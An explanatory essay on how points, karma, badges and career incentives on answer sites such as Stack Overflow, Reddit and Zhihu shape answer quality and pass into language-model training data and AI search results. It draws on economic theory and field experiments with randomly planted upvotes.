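# How contributor incentives on answer platforms shape what models learn as expertise

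## How answers on public forums reach language models

Answer platforms are websites where people answer one another's questions and other users rate the answers. Stack Overflow serves programmers, while Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu cover almost any subject. People write there to help others, but also to earn points, gain status, attract employers or customers, and occasionally for pay. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge amounts of this writing, and AI search tools quote it in their replies. An answer written to earn points can therefore turn up later as a chatbot's advice, and the reader has no easy way to tell.

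The archives are large. *Gaming Expertise Metrics* (Osborne, Nivala and colleagues, 2023) reports over 24 million questions and 35 million answers on Stack Overflow. Reddit has 130 million daily users and more than 100,000 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Posting on Stack Overflow has dropped faster since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, *Good Question!*, 2026), but the old answers can still be copied.

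### One answer and its path

In an invented but ordinary case, a programmer's script cannot fetch a page from a company server because of an error with the server's security certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. The programmer posts the error on Stack Overflow, and six minutes later someone suggests adding one setting, which turns the certificate check off. This makes the error go away, so the programmer marks the reply as the accepted answer, meaning the one that solved the problem. Over the following years, many people with the same error find the page through Google, and some upvote the answer. Its score, the upvotes minus the downvotes, reaches 240. A later reply, which explains how to install the missing certificate, appears below it with a score of 31.

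Both replies remove the error, but with the popular one, the script cannot distinguish the real server from an impostor, and running it doesn't reveal the problem. This kind of security is a hidden quality, meaning a property of an answer that ordinary voters cannot easily check.

A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, may then copy the thread. A model developer may instead take it from a data dump, a bulk file of a site's posts, or pay for access. OPB's *Meet RDDT* (2024) reported a paid licensing deal that lets Google train its models on Reddit's posts. Crawling Reddit has become harder. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the site is hiding more of its content from logged-out visitors to keep scrapers out, and *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a further step in that direction in November.

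Filtering software next sorts the copied pages and drops many of them. If the certificate thread survives, a model might train on it and, a year later, give another programmer the same one-line setting. A model that never trained on the thread might still find it through a search tool and repeat the top answer with a link.

That path has four links:

1. *Motive to text.* What people want affects what they write. Someone after points may answer in six minutes, and someone after customers may recommend a product.
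2. *Text to score.* Voters reward some answers over others, and the ones they reward may or may not be the correct ones.
3. *Score to selection.* Votes, or features of text that go along with votes, affect what enters a training set or a search result.
4. *Selection to model output.* The selected text changes what a model tells its users.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A site could have many answers written to earn points, but voters could downvote them. A training set could contain thousands of copies of the certificate trick, and a model trained on it could still warn against the trick because the model also learned from manuals and security guides. The argument that upvotes make chatbots worse requires all four links to hold for the same kind of answer.

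### Points, privileges and karma

Stack Overflow has the most explicit rules. In *A Dusting of Gamification* (Joel on Software, 2018), the site's co-founder Joel Spolsky recalls that the original idea was little more than ten points for each upvote on an answer. He says upvotes move useful answers to the top of the page and show writers that their effort helped someone. Wachs and colleagues point out that a vote on a question likewise rewards the asker and changes how many people see the post. Because votes do both, it is hard to measure the effect of the reward alone.

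The points add up to a user's reputation, a running total that appears next to the user's name on every post. Osborne and colleagues reproduce the main rules:

| Event | Change in reputation |
|---|---|
| A question or answer receives an upvote | +10 to its writer |
| The asker accepts an answer | +15 to its writer, +2 to the asker |
| A question or answer receives a downvote | −2 to its writer |
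| A user downvotes an answer | −1 to the voter |
| Another user approves a suggested edit | +2 to the editor, up to 1,000 in all |
| A user offers a bounty for an answer | 50 to 500 points, out of that user's own total |

Under these rules, the certificate trick has earned its writer about 2,400 points, and the careful reply about 310. An upvote adds ten points and a downvote removes only two, so a writer gains points from any answer that gets more than one upvote for every five downvotes. For example, an answer with one upvote and four downvotes has a score of −3 but earns its writer two points. Spolsky says the founders kept the penalty small deliberately, because they wanted downvotes to warn readers that an answer was wrong more than to punish its writer.

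The reward for questions has changed more than the reward for answers. Questions earned ten points per upvote when the site launched in 2008. Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) announced a cut to five, on the ground that answers have more intrinsic value and the site should encourage people to write them. In November 2019, Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019) announced a return to ten, arguing that a good question takes skill and that the old rule had undervalued it. Both changes applied retroactively, and the company expected about 2.4 million people to gain reputation from the second without writing anything new. Reputation totals from before and after the 2019 change therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

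Users also gain privileges as their reputation grows. They can upvote at 15 points, downvote at 125, and edit other people's posts without review at 2,000. At 20,000 they become "trusted users", who can vote to delete posts. The median asker in Wachs and colleagues' sample had 15 points, so a single upvote raised that total by two thirds.

When Osborne and colleagues queried Stack Overflow's database in November 2023, only 15 per cent of its 21.6 million accounts had enough points to upvote, and 5 per cent had enough to downvote. More than 70 per cent had exactly one point, and only 11,745, about one in 2,000, had reached trusted status. The scores that model developers inherit from those years thus come from a minority of users, whose right to vote depended on earlier users' votes. The company has since announced "free votes", which let new users vote before they reach the thresholds (Stack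 Overflow, 2025).

For most of its history, Stack Overflow closed questions that asked for opinions because it wanted one right answer to each question. In February 2026, it opened opinion-based questions to all users as an experiment (Stack Overflow, 2026). An upvote on an answer to "which library do you prefer?" means agreement or sympathy, and running code can't settle which answer is right.

Karma, Reddit's vote-based score, inspired Stack Overflow's reputation system, but Spolsky remembers it as just a number after a user's name that "didn't do a single thing". KQED's *Reddit's set to go public. Here's what you should know* describes karma as a measure of contributions that other users find useful, amusing or insightful, so a good joke earns it as readily as a good diagnosis. Karma only approximately reflects an account's votes, according to Reddit help pages quoted in Android Authority's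 *Reddit karma explained*.

Karma has since acquired some uses. Many communities reject posts from accounts with too little of it to guard against spam, though Hutchinson quotes Reddit in August 2026 as hoping that they will rely less on such thresholds. Karma has also affected how much users earn. Neowin's *Reddit announces Contributor Program, making karma actually mean something* sets out the program's 2023 launch terms, under which eligible users received money for "gold", an award from other users. Accounts with 100 to 4,999 karma earned $0.90 per gold, and accounts with more earned $1.

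Quora and Zhihu rely more on audience as an incentive. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) lists Quora among the sites that use reputation and social status to encourage good answers. Quora writers gain upvotes, views and followers. Zhihu works similarly, and its better-known writers can also offer paid consultations.

### Learning a claim and looking it up

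A language model starts out in pretraining, a long first stage in which it processes very large amounts of text and learns to predict each next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) from the words before it. Developers measure its errors with a quantity called the loss, which they try to make small:

$$L = \sum_s w_s L_s$$

Here $s$ runs over the sources of text, such as Wikipedia, Stack Exchange or the general web. $L_s$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the text from source $s$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. The weight $w_s$ is the share of the training text that the developers draw from that source. Raising or lowering it is the simplest form of source weighting. The formula has no term for truth, so predicting a false sentence well lowers the loss just as predicting a true one does. Only other text that contradicts the false sentence might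 protect the model from it.

To show how large such a weight can be, Wachs and colleagues cite The Pile, a widely used open collection of training text from 2020. The Stack Exchange network, of which Stack Overflow is the largest site, contributed roughly 3.4 times as much text to it by weight as Wikipedia did. This figure describes one dataset from before ChatGPT, not the training mix of models used in 2026.

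Midtraining is a shorter stage after pretraining that uses more carefully selected text, often with a larger share of code, mathematics, and questions with answers. There is far too much text for people to read, so developers select it automatically, commonly with a quality classifier. They choose examples of pages they regard as good, train a small model to distinguish these from ordinary web pages, and use it to score the rest. They drop low-scoring pages and may repeat high-scoring ones several times. The classifier measures how closely a page resembles the chosen examples, so a wrong answer that is clear and well formatted can score about as high as a correct one. Some developers have also used vote thresholds directly as filters.

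Votes can enter at a later stage as well, when developers train the model to give replies that people like. For this they need preference data: pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. From these pairs they train a reward model, which gives any answer $A$ a number $r_A$. The usual assumption is that the label favours $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

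so that equal numbers mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 means a probability of about 88 per cent. Training picks the numbers that fit the labels best. The language model then practises, and the developers adjust it toward replies that the reward model scores highly. Paid raters often supply the labels, but a forum thread with two answers and two scores is a ready-made pair. If the certificate thread became such a pair, its label would favour the insecure reply, 240 to 31, and the reward model would learn to favour it.

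Retrieval happens after training, when someone asks the finished model a question. A search tool fetches pages, the system adds their text to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes a reply from that input, usually with links. A deep-research agent repeats the search many times and turns the results into a report with citations.

Forum answers can reach a language model through its training data or through a search tool. In training, one thread is among billions of pages, and its effect blends with that of everything else on the subject. The model usually cannot identify the source of a claim afterwards, and if somebody corrects the answer on the site, the model does not change until its developers train it again. A search tool picks up the correction the next time it fetches the page, and the reader can follow the link and check. But a single retrieved thread can also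 determine the reply. A marketer who wants to influence a model through training has to get past the filters, outweigh the rest of the web and wait for the next model, whereas influencing an AI search result may take only one thread that ranks well.

### Forum posts as expert testimony

Treating a statement as expert testimony means relying on it because of who seems to be making it. A patient who takes a doctor's word about a drug relies on the doctor's licence instead of checking the pharmacology, and can ask whether the doctor is paid to recommend it. Forum text gives a model much less information about the writer, so the main evidence of expertise is usually how the answer is written. Developers often strip usernames, scores and dates when they turn a web page into training text, and even the full page seldom reveals whether the writer is qualified or has something to sell. A search tool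 may return a username and a score, but not the writer's motive.

One natural suggestion is to use reputation scores in place of the missing credentials. Between 2019 and 2021, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 14 Stack Overflow users from the top 2 per cent by reputation about what the scores mean. The interviews lasted between half an hour and nearly two hours each. These users had the most to gain from defending the system, but they were rather frank about it.

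One interviewee had earned 20,000 points for answers about a programming language ten years earlier and was still collecting upvotes on them. Another had a profile that suggested he was skilled in the language Java, but he called himself a beginner. He had answered many questions about Eclipse, a program for writing code, and most of them were also tagged Java. Several interviewees described colleagues who answered the same easy questions repeatedly because that earned the most points. The interviewees put more trust in gold badges for a topic, which require more than 200 answers and a combined score of at least 1,000, though the Java example shows that topic labels can also mislead.

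Stack Overflow contributors also knew that their points had value outside the site. "This game is actually real life and real job opportunities", said a 21-year-old who had received offers from recruiters. One man from a small country found that people at conferences listened to him differently after the host introduced him as a top Stack Overflow user.

Osborne and colleagues conclude that reputation may measure trust and engagement in the community more than knowledge of the subject. They also call editing other people's posts, which can mean just fixing grammar, the fastest way to build up an account. That seems too strong for the high end of the scale, since their own table caps the points from edits at 1,000. It is true at the low end, where 62 approved edits take a new user from one point to 125, enough to downvote answers the user may not understand. The study had only fourteen participants,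 thirteen of them men, so it cannot show how common these habits are. The researchers also did not check whether high-reputation users give more correct answers, which they may well do.

A reader needs no expertise to copy code from an answer, run it, and see whether it works, but only another expert can tell whether the code will be easy to maintain. The vote total counts both readers equally because, in the paper's words, "an upvote is an upvote". A high score on a programming answer is therefore decent evidence that the code ran for the people who tried it. The certificate trick ran for everyone, but its 240 votes are no evidence that it is safe.

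## Theory: what rewards lead answerers to write

The certificate trick won on votes because its flaw was hidden. Employers face a similar problem because some parts of a job are easier to measure than others, and economists studied it long before answer platforms existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Such pay encourages teachers to work on the tested skills, but critics argue that it also encourages them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. It can also encourage cheating. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave her students answers to the state test to improve her own performance rating.

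### Visible and hidden quality

The same reasoning applies to someone who answers questions for points. Write $v$ for the visible quality of the answers, such as whether the code runs and how soon it appears, and $h$ for their hidden quality, such as whether the code is secure. The answerer chooses both to maximise

$$U = w\,v + m\,h - C(v,h)$$

Here $w$ is the reward from votes per unit of visible quality, $m$ is how strongly the answerer privately wants to be right, and $C$ is the time and effort the answer takes. Votes do not depend on $h$.

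The effect of a higher $w$ depends on the cost. Let $C_v$ be the cost of adding slightly more visible quality and $C_h$ the cost of adding slightly more hidden quality. $C_{vv}$ and $C_{hh}$ measure how fast each cost rises as the answerer provides more of the same kind of quality. $C_{vh}$ measures how fast the cost of adding one kind rises as the answerer provides more of the other. If the two compete for effort, $C_{vh}$ is positive. For example, writing one more answer is harder after an evening of checking security manuals.

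1. The answerer improves each kind of quality until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in. So $w = C_v$ and $m = C_h$.
2. Now the site raises $w$ slightly, while $m$ stays the same. Let $v'$ and $h'$ be the resulting changes in $v$ and $h$ per unit of extra reward. For both equations to hold again, $C_{vv}v' + C_{vh}h' = 1$ and $C_{vh}v' + C_{hh}h' = 0$.
3. Solving these two equations gives

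$$v' = \frac{C_{hh}}{C_{vv}C_{hh} - C_{vh}^2}, \qquad h' = \frac{-C_{vh}}{C_{vv}C_{hh} - C_{vh}^2}$$

Economists usually assume that each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, which makes $C_{hh}$ and the denominator positive. Visible quality therefore rises, and hidden quality falls whenever $C_{vh}$ is positive. The answerer wants to be right as much as before, but working on correctness now means giving up more points.

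For example, take $C = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}vh$ and $m = 1$. As the reward rises, the answerer's best choices are:

| Reward $w$ | Visible quality $v$ | Hidden quality $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The result reverses if $C_{vh}$ is negative, meaning that work on one kind of quality makes the other easier to improve. A programmer who tests an answer before posting it may find both a bug that voters would notice and one they wouldn't. A larger reward for votes would then raise both kinds of quality.

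In a simpler example, again with invented numbers, an answerer on Stack Overflow can spend an hour writing either six quick answers that average 1.5 upvotes each or two careful ones that average 3. At ten points per upvote, the quick answers earn 90 points and the careful ones earn 60. Voters prefer the careful answers, giving each twice as many upvotes, but each takes three times as long to write and would need 4.5 upvotes to earn the same points per hour.

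Suppose the answerer also gets satisfaction worth $x$ points from each careful answer, and none from a quick one. The careful hour is then worth $60 + 2x$, which is more than the quick hour's 90 when $x$ is above 15. If the site doubled the points for an upvote, the quick hour would earn 180 points and the careful hour 120, so $x$ would have to exceed 30. Everyone with an $x$ between 15 and 30 would switch to quick answers.

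Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how strong the reward should be. Let $B_v$ and $B_h$ be the value to readers of one more unit of visible and hidden quality. Leaving out random errors in measurement, the best reward is

$$w^* = B_v - B_h\,\frac{C_{vh}}{C_{hh}}$$

The site should reward visible quality at its value to readers, minus the value of the hidden quality it displaces. In the table's example, the ratio $C_{vh}/C_{hh}$ is one half, so the best reward is zero once hidden quality is worth twice as much to readers as visible quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage beats any performance pay for a job that is worthless without its unmeasured part. The proof assumes that workers will do some work without an incentive, which seems true of people who answer strangers' questions for free.

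They also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and someone else does the rest. An answer platform could give points for answers and leave security checks to reviewers who earn nothing from votes.

### Attention as the reward

The multitask model describes one person who has already decided to take part. On a public site, rewards also affect who takes part. In *Incentivizing high-quality user-generated content*, Ghosh and McAfee (2011) model contributors who want exposure, for whatever reason, and who choose whether to post and how good to make the post. Ghosh and McAfee look for a free-entry equilibrium, in which no contributor would gain by leaving or changing the quality of their posts, and no outsider would gain by joining.

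If exposure does not depend on quality, people write many poor posts. Good posts take more work to write and get no more readers, so people keep adding low-effort ones until each gets barely enough attention to be worth writing.

Ghosh and McAfee's remedy is to show each post to a fixed number of viewers and remove it unless all of them rate it positively. With ten viewers, for example, a post that each viewer likes with probability 0.95 survives about 60 per cent of the time, while one that each likes with probability 0.7 survives about 3 per cent. A modest difference in quality therefore produces a roughly twentyfold difference in exposure. With a suitable number of raters, quality approaches the best possible as the audience grows, and the number of contributors also keeps growing.

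Most sites rank posts instead of removing them. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content*, Ghosh and Hummel (2014) find that when posts are ranked by ratings, even the worst post that contributors choose to write approaches the best possible quality as attention grows without limit. Ranking also leads to higher quality than distributing attention in proportion to positive ratings, because under ranking a slightly better post can attract far more readers.

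When attention is limited, a strict site that hides weak answers also reduces the total reward on offer. In *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012), contributors decide whether to enter, and rewards depend on rank. Ghosh (2012), in *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, applies this to sites like Quora and Stack Overflow and concludes that when poor answers take little effort to write, the site should display all but the worst one. Srinivasan (2023) gives a different reason to tolerate weak posts. Contributors value their first bit of attention much more than later bits, so a platform that gives some attention to weak posts can end up with more good ones.

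These results are the strongest theoretical case for voting, but they treat quality as a single number that ratings measure with some error. The certificate trick would easily pass the ten-viewer test. Ghosh acknowledges that quality has several dimensions in practice, and that the models leave out strategic voting even though the people who rate an answer are often competing with its writer.

### Answering early or holding back

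Points also affect when people answer. *Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2009) models Yahoo! Answers, where the asker chose one best answer. In the model, each user has one piece of relevant information and chooses a round in which to add it to what others have posted. The asker closes the question once the total value of the answers passes a threshold known only to the asker. The point goes to the most recent answer, or to one chosen at random if several were posted in the same round.

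What users do depends on whether their answers are substitutes or complements. For "Where should I have lunch in Times Square?", the answers are substitutes because a second restaurant adds less than the first. For "What should I do for a one-day visit to Boston?", they are complements because a walking route and a place to eat along it are worth more together than apart.

For example, suppose two users have pieces that are together worth 4 to the asker, whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. If both users post at once, each wins with probability one half.

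- *Substitutes.* One piece alone is worth 3, so a single early answer closes the question three times out of four. A user who waits wins only a quarter of the time, and both post immediately.
- *Complements.* One piece alone is worth 1, so a single early answer closes the question only a quarter of the time. A user who waits wins three times out of four, and both hold back until the last round.

Jain and colleagues prove that the same happens with any number of users. They also study other rules. If the asker gives a point to each of several recent answers, users may reply early to complementary questions, but they may also reply late to both kinds of question. This rule can require rewarding many people. With ten users, and each piece worth twice the one before, the asker must reward at least six to get early answers. Dividing points according to how much each answer added can also bring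 early replies, but the asker has to assign a value to every contribution.

In this model all the information is true and answering takes no effort, so it can explain why people answer early or late but not why they answer incorrectly. The best-answer rule also differs from Stack Overflow's system, where an answer can collect votes as soon as it appears. Early voting gives writers a reason to post quickly even when waiting would let them write a better answer.

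### Badges and status

Badges reward a total built up over many answers. Some, like those on Stack Overflow, go to everyone who reaches a fixed standard, while others go to the top contributors. *Incentives, gamification, and game theory* (Easley and Ghosh, 2016) compares the two. If a fixed standard is too high, there is an equilibrium in which nobody takes part. A badge for, say, the top ten contributors avoids this, because the first contributor to an empty site could win it with hardly any work. However, the number of winners has to be fixed in advance rather than set as a share of participants.

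Whether the site should announce how many people hold a badge depends on how the badge's value changes with that number. In Liu and Miao's summary of the result, publishing the number increases effort if the value function is convex and reduces it if the function is concave.

*Social Status and Badge Design* (Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis, 2013) assumes that a badge is valuable only because others lack it. A user of ability $a$ who contributes an amount $b$ gets $S(t) - b/a$, where $t$ is the share of other users with an equal or better badge and $S(t)$ is the value of that status. The scheme that produces the most contributions is a leaderboard with a cut-off: users below a threshold all get the lowest badge, and those above it are ranked individually. When status has diminishing returns, a single badge with a well-chosen threshold produces at least a quarter of the contributions that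 the leaderboard does.

The aim in this model is to maximise the total of $b$, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. Immorlica and colleagues note that a site could count only contributions above a certain quality. That works when quality is visible, but otherwise the site would first need someone who can check it.

A badge can also change how people spend their time. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models each user as having a preferred mix of activities, such as answering, voting and doing things away from the site. A user who departs from that mix loses utility, and the loss grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the shift quadruples the loss. A badge is worth more the sooner it arrives, because the user might leave the site before earning it. Users therefore shift toward the rewarded activity, and shift further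 as they approach the threshold. If a badge requires 200 answers, someone with 190 has a stronger reason to post ten more than someone with 20 does.

In the multitask argument, the effect of rewards on hidden quality depends on what answerers give up to write more, and their preferred mix of activities includes time away from the site. Hidden quality probably suffers if they spend an hour less checking earlier answers, but it need not suffer if they watch an hour less television.

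### Employers, customers and the wish to help

Points also have value because of who sees them. In economics, a signal is a costly action that reveals something an observer cannot check directly. It works only if it costs more for people who lack the quality in question. Suppose a recruiter's interest is worth 10 to anyone with a gold badge, and earning the badge costs a skilled programmer 6 and an unskilled one 14. Only the skilled programmer earns it, so the recruiter can infer skill from the badge. If the unskilled programmer can get the badge for 8 by answering the same easy questions repeatedly, both earn it and the recruiter can't use it to tell them apart.

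Signalling can also improve hidden quality if the audience includes experts. An engineer who is hiring may read an applicant's answers and notice the disabled certificate check. An applicant who expects this has a career reason to be careful, in addition to wanting to be right.

Some people answer questions to find customers. Jain and colleagues cite a survey of 26 users of Knowledge-iN, South Korea's largest answer site, who named promoting a personal business among their motives, along with points and altruism. A plumber who recommends his own firm earns money when readers believe him, whether or not the advice is good. Votes help him mainly by bringing more readers.

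Rewards can also weaken the wish to help, an effect called crowding out. A volunteer who enjoys helping strangers may enjoy it less once it resembles badly paid work. In the multitask model, this means $m$ falls as $w$ rises. In the earlier table, raising $w$ from 0.8 to 1.4 cut hidden quality from 0.8 to 0.4. If the same change also reduced $m$ from 1 to 0.88, hidden quality would fall to 0.24. Crowding out lowers hidden quality even when the two kinds of quality do not compete for time, because $m$ is the only motive for hidden quality in the model.

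Higher pay may also improve only the visible features of an answer, such as its length. *Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2008) reports a field experiment at Google Answers, a paid question service, in which higher prices led to longer answers but not better ones.

### An exchange between a forum and a model provider

AI companies may also start to influence which questions people answer. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) design an exchange in which a model provider proposes questions that its model handles badly, and a forum chooses which to publish. The provider gets human answers to learn from, and the forum gets traffic. They rule out payment partly because volunteers may leave if they feel others are making money from their unpaid work (crowding out). They also worry that a forum with a corporate sponsor would gradually adopt the sponsor's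 priorities.

The provider values a question by its perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar the text is to the language model. Perplexity equals $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the model's average loss per word fragment, here over at most the first 64 fragments of the question. A perplexity of 10 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely fragments. The forum values a question by its page views, adjusted to make different weeks and communities comparable.

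Fono and colleagues compared the popularity of about 396,000 questions from five Stack Exchange communities with how unfamiliar the questions were to three small open models. The rank correlation averaged −0.064, on a scale from −1 to 1. They call this misalignment, but the correlation is close to zero, so popular questions are about as likely as unpopular ones to be unfamiliar to the model.

They then simulated a year of weekly rounds. Each week, the provider proposed 100 questions, and the forum published up to 50 that a classifier predicted would be popular. A provider that proposed the most unfamiliar questions did rather poorly, because the forum rejected many of them. It did better when it multiplied each question's perplexity by the chance that the forum would accept it, estimated from past decisions.

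The benchmark was an ideal case in which both sides reveal their valuations and choose the questions together. When neither side shared its valuations, the provider obtained 51 to 63 per cent of its benchmark value and the forum 58 to 70 per cent. Random proposals gave the provider about 14 to 16 per cent and the forum about 37 per cent. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the benchmark used the best result found for each side separately.

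That is a decent result for two parties that keep their valuations private, but no real forum took part and nobody answered the proposed questions. High perplexity is also a doubtful measure of what a model could learn. One high-scoring question is titled "GitHub uploaded file output trouble", and its broken phrasing may be why it is hard to predict. Neither side's value depends on whether the answers are correct, so both could do well even if the forum filled with bad advice.

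### When votes raise hidden quality

The multitask model assumes that voters miss hidden quality entirely, while the attention models assume that ratings reflect all of quality. Real voters presumably fall somewhere in between, and a small extension of the earlier example covers the whole range. Suppose voters reward hidden quality at a fraction $s$ of the rate for visible quality, so that votes bring in $w(v + sh)$. Let $c$ be the strength of the competition for effort, which was 0.5 in the table, and let $k$ be the amount by which $m$ falls for each unit of extra reward. The change in hidden quality per unit of extra reward is then

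$$h' = \frac{s - c - k}{1 - c^2}$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1. Stronger rewards improve hidden quality only if $s$ is greater than $c + k$. With $c$ at 0.5 and no crowding out, voters would have to reward hidden quality at more than half the rate for visible quality. With $k$ at 0.2, as in the crowding-out example, they would have to reward it at more than 70 per cent of that rate.

A site can try to raise $s$ by giving experts more say or by reviewing posts. Chen, Xu and Whinston (2011) model reputation systems in *Moderated Online Communities and Quality of User-Generated Content* and find that adding moderation generally improves the quality of information, because it changes what strategic commenters gain from being useful. This improvement depends on moderators who can recognise good information. Competitors who vote down one another's answers, or friends who vote up one another's, would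 reduce $s$.

The models do not give values for $s$, $c$ and $k$, which probably differ between subjects. Anyone can check a Sudoku solution, so $s$ should be close to 1 for Sudoku, but it may be close to 0 for the security of a script. Small differences can also matter. If $c$ is 0.5 and there is no crowding out, doubling the points for an upvote would improve hidden quality on a site where $s$ is 0.6 and reduce it on one where $s$ is 0.4.

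## Experiments on votes, badges, careers and pay

The theoretical models do not establish how strongly people respond to points, and neither do a site's ordinary records. People with many upvotes tend to write many answers, but they may do so because they like answering questions. Researchers therefore either assign rewards at random or study cases where a reward appeared, or stopped mattering, for some outside reason.

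### One anonymous upvote

From June to October 2022, Wachs and colleagues gave upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow. A script scanned the site four times a day and sorted the questions it picked into three groups that received zero, one or two upvotes. Askers could not see who had voted. The final sample contains 22,856 questions, each by a different person. The researchers checked whether each person posted again.

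Among people who got no planted upvote, 27.1 per cent asked another question within four weeks and 16.3 per cent answered somebody else's. Among those who got one, 28.8 per cent asked and 18.4 per cent answered, relative increases of 6.3 and 12.9 per cent. Nearly 50 people had to be upvoted to produce one additional answerer. By twelve weeks the effect on asking was too small to detect, while the effect on answering was still 6.4 per cent. A second upvote had no measurable further effect, but a small benefit remains possible because the experiment had at most a 30 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed.

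All of these findings concern whether people contribute, not whether their answers are correct. Someone who posted one dangerous suggestion counts the same as someone who posted ten careful answers, and Wachs and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw conclusions about the quality of answers.

An upvote on a question makes the asker more likely to answer other people's questions, partly because more people see an upvoted question and reply to it. Among questions with no answer at the start, a planted upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points and the share of askers who went on to answer someone else by 2.3 points. For replies to explain that whole 2.3-point effect, getting one would have to make a person about 29 points (2.3/7.9) more likely to answer. In the control group, people who got a reply were 18.7 points more likely to answer than people who didn't, so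 replies can explain at most about two thirds of the effect. For the effect on asking more questions, the same calculation requires a difference of 34 points, but the observed difference was 6.8, so replies explain at most a fifth. Much of the apparent response to points may therefore be a response to getting help.

The weakest part of the study is attrition. About a third of the questions disappeared from the data, mostly because they were deleted. The losses were 32.8 per cent in the control group, 31.5 per cent with one upvote and 28.5 per cent with two. If upvotes kept some questions online, the groups no longer contain the same kinds of people. Wachs and colleagues allow for this by removing the surplus people from the upvoted groups in the most and the least favourable way. With both upvoted groups combined, the effect on answering could then be anywhere from −1.2 to +2.9 points, and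 the effect on asking from −1.3 to +2.8. They call the results robust to this test, which is true for the group with a single upvote, where the range for answering is 0.9 to 2.8 points, but not for the headline figures of 6.3 and 12.9 per cent.

Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, ran a similar experiment on answers after ChatGPT had come out. Every night from the end of August 2023 to January 2024, between midnight and five in the morning, Jiang manually upvoted three-day-old answers with scores of zero or more, using accounts that had earned the right to vote by answering programming questions. A random half of the 12,182 people in the sample received one upvote each. Within three weeks, 30.5 per cent of those who got the upvote had written another answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of the control group, an increase of roughly 15 per cent. The gap was still about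 four percentage points four months later. Two separate teams have found that one vote makes people answer more, which is decent evidence that the effect is real.

The upvote had less effect on experienced writers, raising the rate of answering by 23 per cent among people with five to ten earlier answers but by only 9 per cent among those with more than ten. This matters for training data because experienced writers produce most of the text. People in Jiang's sample had written a median of four answers and a mean of 18, so the more active half must have written nearly nine tenths of the total.

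The ten points from an upvote also bring the next privilege closer, and Jiang used this to test whether people answer to earn privileges. Someone within ten points of a threshold gets the privilege as soon as the upvote arrives, and the next one is then further away. If privileges were the main attraction, the upvote should discourage that person. Instead, answering rose by 4.0 points in this group. It rose by 5.5 points among people whom the upvote brought within ten points of a threshold, but the difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance.

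Jiang then fitted a model of these choices and simulated a site without privileges, where the share of people who contribute fell to 84 per cent of its normal level. Without the other value of reputation, which combines status with the pleasure of helping, it fell to 26 per cent. The simulation cannot show which of those two matters. Jiang calls the estimates precise, but the two estimates for privileges are only about twice their standard errors, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

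People who received upvotes also voted more. The share who downvoted anything rose by 1.1 percentage points, from 5.5 per cent. Part of the increase may have occurred because ten extra reputation points carry some users past the thresholds for voting.

*When Recognition Outweighs Popularity* (White, 2025) describes an experiment by Mengxia Zhang and co-authors on Zhihu that randomly gave 1,696 users either extra upvotes or extra followers. Users given upvotes wrote more answers for over three months, but those given followers did not, and some of them who were already prominent wrote less. Zhang's explanation is that an upvote rewards a particular answer, while followers reward the person, who may then feel less need to earn status.

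Rewards can also change what people write about. Wachs and colleagues cite an experiment on Reddit by Burtch and colleagues (2022), in which people who received Gold awards posted more, but their new posts also became more like the one that had won the award.

### Early votes and page position

An upvote also affects later voters. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this by randomly altering the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site over five months. According to MIT News, the site works much like Reddit. A planted upvote made positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the final rating by 25 per cent on average. Planted downvotes had no comparable effect because other users corrected them. The herding varied by topic and with whether voters were seeing the opinions of friends or enemies.

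The effect on Reddit was smaller and worked in both directions. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) found that a random upvote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average, and a random downvote lowered it by 5 per cent. The upvote also made a post about 25 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. This is presumably why people buy early votes.

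Suppose two equally good answers would each have ended with a score of 20, but one gets a lucky early upvote and finishes at 25. A developer who turns the pair into preference data would train a reward model on a difference in quality that does not exist. Herding of this size matters when scores are close, but it cannot explain a gap of 240 to 31, so the certificate trick must have won mostly for other reasons.

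One of those reasons could be its place on the page, since an early lead puts an answer higher up, where more people read it. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to choose the most correct answers to questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. In one version, they sorted the answers by randomly assigned scores, so the top answers were no better than the rest. Workers who saw eight answers still chose one from the top half of the page 68 per cent of the time, and those who saw two chose the top one 58 per cent of the time. But when two answers appeared without scores, workers preferred the bottom one.

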